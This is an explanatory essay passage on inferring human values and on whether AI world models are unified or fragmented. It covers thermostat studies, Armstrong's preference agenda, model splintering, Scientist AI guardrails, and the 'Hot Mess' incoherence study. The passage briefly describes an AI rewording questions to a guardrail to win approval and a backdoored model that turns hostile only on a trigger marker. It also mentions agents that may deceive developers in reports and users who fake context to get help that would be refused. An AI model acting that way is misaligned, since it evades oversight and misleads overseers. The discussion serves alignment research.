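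Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, based on a few small studies. Of the 12 people he interviewed in depth, two gave the full theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a survey of 43 students, the share who would set the dial above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24 to 46 percent, depending on which similar situations earlier questions had mentioned. So context may affect which theory people use. Kempton suspected that most people combine the two theories, though he had no formal data for this. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* later described inaccurate models of heating systems among people in Britain too.

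Bill, one of the people Kempton interviewed, compared the thermostat to an accelerator pedal. When he was cold, he might turn it up high for a while and then turn it down. But he felt that this was sinful, and that he ought to choose the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. When he did that, he acted like someone who believed the feedback theory. During the interview, he worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later, he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

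A high setting can also make sense to someone who understands thermostats. When the air reaches 21 degrees, the walls and furniture are still cold, so the person still feels cold. Kempton points out that heating the air above the normal temperature for a while would make them comfortable sooner. An observer therefore has at least three explanations for a setting of 30. Watching when the person turns the dial down, or asking them, would help distinguish between these explanations.

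### Building values from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can never establish what someone wants. Someone who sets a thermostat to 30 degrees might want 30 degrees and be good at getting it, or want 21 and misunderstand the dial. They might even want the house as cold as possible and be wrong about everything they do. All three explanations fit the behaviour, and choosing the simplest does not reliably identify the right one. An AI therefore needs some assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions.

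In 2019, Armstrong proposed a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score. The AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, according to the Future of Life Institute (2019), but people would first have to build in the right assumptions and methods. The main assumption is that preferences exist inside people's mental models. Armstrong considers these preferences vague and contradictory. As inspiration, he tells a story, which he says is not literally true, about evolution producing agents that model their surroundings only when they need to and have no consistent overall model.

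He starts with *partial preferences*. Each one compares situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same, such as being rich or poor, or taking a dark alley or a lit street. The AI would then build a utility function roughly as follows:

1. It identifies partial preferences, for instance by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change what the person thinks.
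2. It gives each preference a weight for how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to cases the person has not considered. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
4. It adds the results together according to their weights.

People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. These can raise or lower the weights given to other preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic commentary, describes the process as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down.

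This method should handle the thermostat example well. The person would choose 21 degrees if asked whether they would rather spend the evening at 21 or 30. They set the thermostat to 30 because of a false belief about furnaces, and Armstrong wants to remove preferences that depend on factual mistakes.

Combining preferences without losing any of them is hard. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong explains that his own first method fails because it can give two options the same score even though the person prefers one of them in the only direct comparison. For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday to a walk, a walk to a film, and a film to washing up. If an option gains half a point each time it wins and loses half a point each time it loses, the walk and the film both score zero. The method loses the preference for the walk over the film, even though the person's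 preferences are consistent. Asking about the remaining pairs would put the walk ahead, but nobody can ask about every pair of possible futures.

### Whether there is a right answer

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about learning human values, Charlie Steiner doubts that a person has a single set of true values for an AI to find. According to one of the posts, *Goodhart*, several accounts of what a person wants can fit the facts equally well. They can all be acceptable models of the same person, so an AI shouldn't treat them as competing guesses about one true set of values.

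Bill, for example, may want to be warm quickly but feel guilty about it, or he may want to live frugally but sometimes give in to temptation. Both accounts predict that he will sometimes turn the dial up and sometimes endure the cold. Steiner thinks that even exact knowledge of a person's brain could leave room for different conclusions about what they want. Steiner is therefore denying that there is one correct model of Bill, which goes further than saying that Bill has several models of the world.

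An AI that serves Bill still has to set a temperature, and a common objection to Armstrong's plan is that no neutral method can combine conflicting preferences. Suppose the AI scores Bill's comfort and frugality from 0 to 100 and weights them equally, and that turning the dial up lowers his frugality score by 10 points. If the comfort scale runs from hypothermia to perfect warmth, 20 more minutes in a chilly room might lower his comfort score by 2 points, so he should wait. If the scale covers only the options he has tonight, the same 20 minutes might lower it by 100 points, so he should turn the dial up. Whoever chooses the scale therefore makes part of the decision for him. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper problem that some values may be *incommensurable*, in which case no scale for comparing them would be correct and a utility function would conceal this.

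Armstrong accepts that his method constructs a utility function instead of discovering one. He would settle many conflicts using the person's own meta-preferences, so Bill's comfort would count for less if Bill wished he cared less about it. He also thinks conflicting preferences usually allow some compromise. He hopes the details of how the preferences are combined will matter little, because any reasonable combination should include people's strong and general preferences, such as the wish not to be killed, and so rule out disasters.

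The last reply is the most important for safety, but it does not help choose between the two accounts of Bill. Meta-preferences don't remove the problem either, since they can conflict and someone still has to decide how to combine them. Armstrong also recognises that many people would reject a set of values simply because a machine had told them the values were theirs.

If Steiner is right, a method cannot fail by missing a person's true values, because there are none. This makes the task less hopeless but removes the obvious way to check the result. People would have to judge the method in other ways, such as by whether they accept its description of them.

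### When a concept stops fitting

People state their goals in terms of the models they have, and a goal can become ambiguous when the model changes. Armstrong calls this *model splintering* in *Generalised models*. A concept that was clear in one model corresponds to several different things in a better one, and the original goal doesn't determine which matters.

One example, from AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is the concept of mass. In Newton's physics an object has one mass, however fast it moves. In special relativity, "mass" can mean the mass an object has at rest, or a quantity that grows with its speed:

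relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

An object's relativistic mass is its rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. Suppose an engineer tells an AI to keep the mass of a spacecraft's cargo below 1,000 kg. In an airliner the two kinds of mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the engineer never had to choose between them. But at 60 percent of the speed of light, cargo with a rest mass of 900 kg has a relativistic mass of 1,125 kg, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on which kind of mass the AI uses. To choose correctly, the AI has to know why the engineer wanted a limit.

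Everyday concepts can splinter too when they meet new cases. Someone who prefers "natural" food may associate the word with food that is healthy, traditional and free of pollution, qualities that often go together in the food they know. Meat grown in a factory from animal cells might be healthy and unpolluted but hardly traditional, and the person may never have considered which of these qualities they cared about.

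An agent with one world model faces this problem whenever the model improves, but an agent with many local models might face it every day, because a goal stated in the terms of one model has to be translated each time the agent switches to another. For example, a household robot might learn in the kitchen that "clean" means free of germs and in the living room that it means tidy. If someone asks it to clean the nursery, it could either disinfect the room or tidy it.

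Armstrong recommends that an AI be cautious or ask for help at these transitions. He distinguishes cases where people know the answer from cases where they don't. If an AI has to stack one block on another and flips a block over instead, any person could tell it that this doesn't count. If people themselves are unsure what they value in the new situation, asking them more questions may not be enough.

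The robot also has to detect when it needs help. One reader of Armstrong's work imagined an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. It would label a white cat a dog. Its model would not have changed, so an alarm triggered only by model changes would not go off.

### Safety proposals that rely on a world model

Some researchers want to use an explicit world model to make AI safe. Some of their proposals would be weakened more than others if an AI's knowledge turned out to be split among many local models.

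David Dalrymple and colleagues describe one approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. That model has to be consistent, because in classical logic anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a dangerous system is safe.

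The AI's own knowledge can be as fragmented as Lewis's, since the proof concerns what the system does and uses a separate model of the world. Engineers could also build one model for an insulin pump and another for a railway signal, and prove each system safe without a model of everything. Combining such proofs is difficult. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the parts of a single system may already contain different assumptions about uncertainty, acceptable risk and operating conditions. For example, engineers might prove that a self-driving car is safe when visibility is at least 50 metres, while the car's monitor warns of fog only below 30 metres. At 40 metres the proof no longer applies, but the monitor gives no warning, even though each part works as designed.

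In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a question. The system could also act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

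Scientist AI can consider theories that contradict each other, because a weighted mixture of theories is still one joint distribution. But its answers to different questions must be consistent. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harming someone, and a factory's AI proposes to release a chemical into a river. When asked, the guardrail gives a 0.5 percent probability that the release will harm anyone, but a 3 percent probability that it will harm anyone who lives by the river. No joint distribution allows this, because the first probability already includes harm to people who live by the river. Whether the guardrail blocks the release then depends on which question it is asked, and an AI seeking approval could look for the wording that gives the lowest probability.

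If knowledge is local, this kind of guardrail can't be trusted with every sort of question, though it might still work for a narrow range of harms that its developers have tested thoroughly. Developers could also ask each question in several ways and act on the highest probability of harm. This would make the guardrail more cautious, but it would also block more harmless actions.

Thane Ruthenis's proposal depends most directly on how an AI's knowledge is organised. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argues that people could make an AI safe if they could read and edit its world model, even if they didn't understand its plans and values. They could find the concept they wanted the AI to care about, such as obeying instructions as intended, and train it to pursue that. Or they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker to use it.

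Ruthenis expects an advanced AI to store all its concepts in a consistent format, because its planner and other parts need access to any of them. If so, researchers could work out the format once and then read the whole world model, instead of decoding each concept separately. He acknowledges evidence against this in existing language models. Researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers about the tower reflected the edit, but its answers about Rome did not mention the tower. Changing a fact about cheese also did not change its answers about particular cheeses.

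Ruthenis's plan needs a common format more than a consistent picture. Two contradictory maps of Princeton are equally easy to read if they use the same symbols, and a researcher who could read both would see that they conflicted. The plan runs into trouble if each local model has its own format, because researchers who could read some of the models might still correct the AI's concept of harm in one place and leave a different version in another. Richens and colleagues' method recovers a world model from an agent's choices, so it avoids the question of format, but it would have to be repeated in every context.

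Even if we could read a world model perfectly, it might not contain the right target for alignment. Ruthenis suspects that people may be too incoherent for "human values" to refer to anything definite, and suggests alternative targets, such as the process people use to work out their values.

### Testing when behaviour depends on context

Developers usually test an AI's safety in some situations, then assume that it will behave similarly in others. This assumption is better supported if a single world model controls the AI's behaviour everywhere, because every test is then a test of that model. Good behaviour in one context is weaker evidence about another if the AI uses a different model in each.

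Suppose a tester tries an AI agent in 40 kinds of situation and it behaves well in all of them. The tester began with no expectation about how often the agent would have a fault in any given kind of situation, and has no reason to think the untested kinds are worse. The probability of a fault in the next kind of situation is then 1/42, or about 2 percent, by the same calculation an animal could use to predict shocks. But if users put the agent in ten further kinds of situation, the probability of a fault in at least one of them is about 20 percent. Repeating the original tests a thousand times each would barely reduce this probability, because the repeats provide little information about new kinds of situation.

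In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that perfect alignment is impossible because nobody can anticipate every situation a generally intelligent agent will meet. He thinks developers should aim for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. This is a position paper, and its standard leaves open how rare the exceptions must be. An agent that copies itself and handles millions of requests a day could do a lot of damage even if its behaviour is almost always acceptable.

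Testers who know which features an agent uses to recognise its context can do better than choosing situations at random, because they can vary those features and see whether its behaviour changes. The most worrying feature would be anything that distinguishes a test from normal use. In the experiments on insecure code, a model that was hostile only when a certain marker appeared would have passed any test that left the marker out.

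### Inconsistent answers and conflicting models

An AI may also behave differently when the context has not changed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing unpredictable things that serve no goal. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into two parts:

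error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much the answers spread around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 21. A model that always answers 25 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 17 half the time and 25 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

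Hägele and colleagues tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The study's most reliable finding was that more of the models' error came from variance the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models were more accurate, but their errors became more consistent only on easy tasks. On hard tasks, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size.

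A long chain of reasoning may be partly a sign that the model is already having difficulty, rather than the cause of the incoherence. When a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same problem, its errors became much less consistent. But when the researchers allowed more reasoning, errors became slightly more consistent.

The study uses "incoherence" to mean errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which is different from having beliefs that no joint distribution can reproduce. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. If it thinks 17 and 25 are equally likely and picks one at random each time, it will get the maximum score for incoherence even though its beliefs are consistent with each other.

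A fragmented model can also get the minimum score. If a model always answers 17 to a question in French and 25 to the same question in English, researchers who repeat the question in only one language will find no variance. They will find the conflict only by comparing the two languages. Lewis's mistakes about Princeton were of this kind, since he would have pointed the same way every time he was on the train.

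The researchers' smallest experiment also suggests that variance can come from something other than conflicting models. They trained networks to imitate a simple step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably. These networks had only one narrow task, so they had little opportunity to form conflicting models of the world.

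The difference affects what developers should do. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task makes errors more consistent, though this may be impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone. But combining 100 answers to the French question would still give 17.

### Whether fragmentation makes AI safer

An AI that can't combine its knowledge should find it harder to carry out a complicated harmful plan. Ruthenis's chess-playing AI, for example, could not plan to win by starting an argument if it kept its knowledge of people separate from its knowledge of chess. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have.

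Local models could also keep an agent's plans within normal limits. An agent that fetches medicine using a model of how people shop will consider which pharmacy is open and how to pay, while an agent that searches everything it knows might also consider breaking in. The first agent is safer as long as it learned its shopping model from the behaviour of decent people and uses that model when it should.

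But accidents can also be disastrous. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They add that an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal its developers trained into it, so they think researchers should pay relatively more attention to mistakes in the goals that training rewards.

Fragmentation limits how far good lessons spread, as well as bad ones. An agent that has learned not to deceive customers may not apply that lesson when it writes reports for its developers. An agent with contradictory knowledge can still have a single goal. Lewis could have used both of his maps to get to the same meeting, and would have had trouble only where the route required him to combine them.

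The protection that fragmentation offers is also likely to weaken as AI improves. An agent that becomes competent at long tasks in several contexts has to model their shared facts more accurately, which limits how much its models can disagree. Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce fragmentation, since customers want an assistant that remembers what it learned in earlier conversations. Fragmentation may therefore make some current systems less dangerous, but it would be unwise to rely on it in more capable ones.

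### One standard or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces some disagreements about AI risk to different ideas of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. They tend to worry about a superintelligent agent with goals that span every domain, and look for general methods of alignment. Pluralists think intelligence consists of many capacities that depend on context and cannot be ranked on one scale. They tend to worry about particular harms, such as bias in criminal justice or misinformation, and look for a different remedy in each area.

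Realists also tend to support laws based on how capable an AI system is, whatever people use it for, while pluralists prefer laws for particular uses. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of the latter.

Evidence that agents use many local models does not prove the pluralists right. In the COIN account of how people learn movements, a person has many memories but uses the same method of inference to choose among them, so a realist could call that method the single capacity. Many of the pluralists' examples also compare different species. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, which suits a landscape with few landmarks but would work badly in a forest. This shows that different animals can need different models, but not that any one animal has several. People can also mix the two views, since someone who believes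 in a single general capacity might still test an AI separately for medicine and for driving because no general test is good enough yet.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, take a pluralist view of values, rejecting the assumption that ideally rational people would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. They argue that societies stay peaceful because people have laws, customs and institutions for living with lasting disagreements. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours. On this view, an AI usually fails by breaking the norms of the situation it is in. For example, a blunt answer may seem honest in one culture and insulting in another, so an assistant trained in only one will sometimes offend people in the other.

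An AI could follow different norms in different places while using one consistent model of the world. That model could include the fact that people in one office expect blunt criticism and people in another do not. But the AI would need to recognise which office it is in. If it got the context wrong, it would follow the wrong norms, and a dishonest user could describe a false context to get help that the AI would normally refuse.

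The norms of different groups also conflict. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Both sides have norms that apply to the cake, so an AI can't decide what to do just by following the local norm. Leibo and colleagues would rely on courts, negotiation and compromise in such cases. They also accept that some rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, have very wide support.

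They go further than many pluralists because they don't assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact. They think cultures also differ in their standards of evidence. This position is harder to reconcile with safety. An AI can reasonably give blunt advice to one engineer and tactful advice to another, but if both ask how much weight the same bridge can carry, they need the same number.
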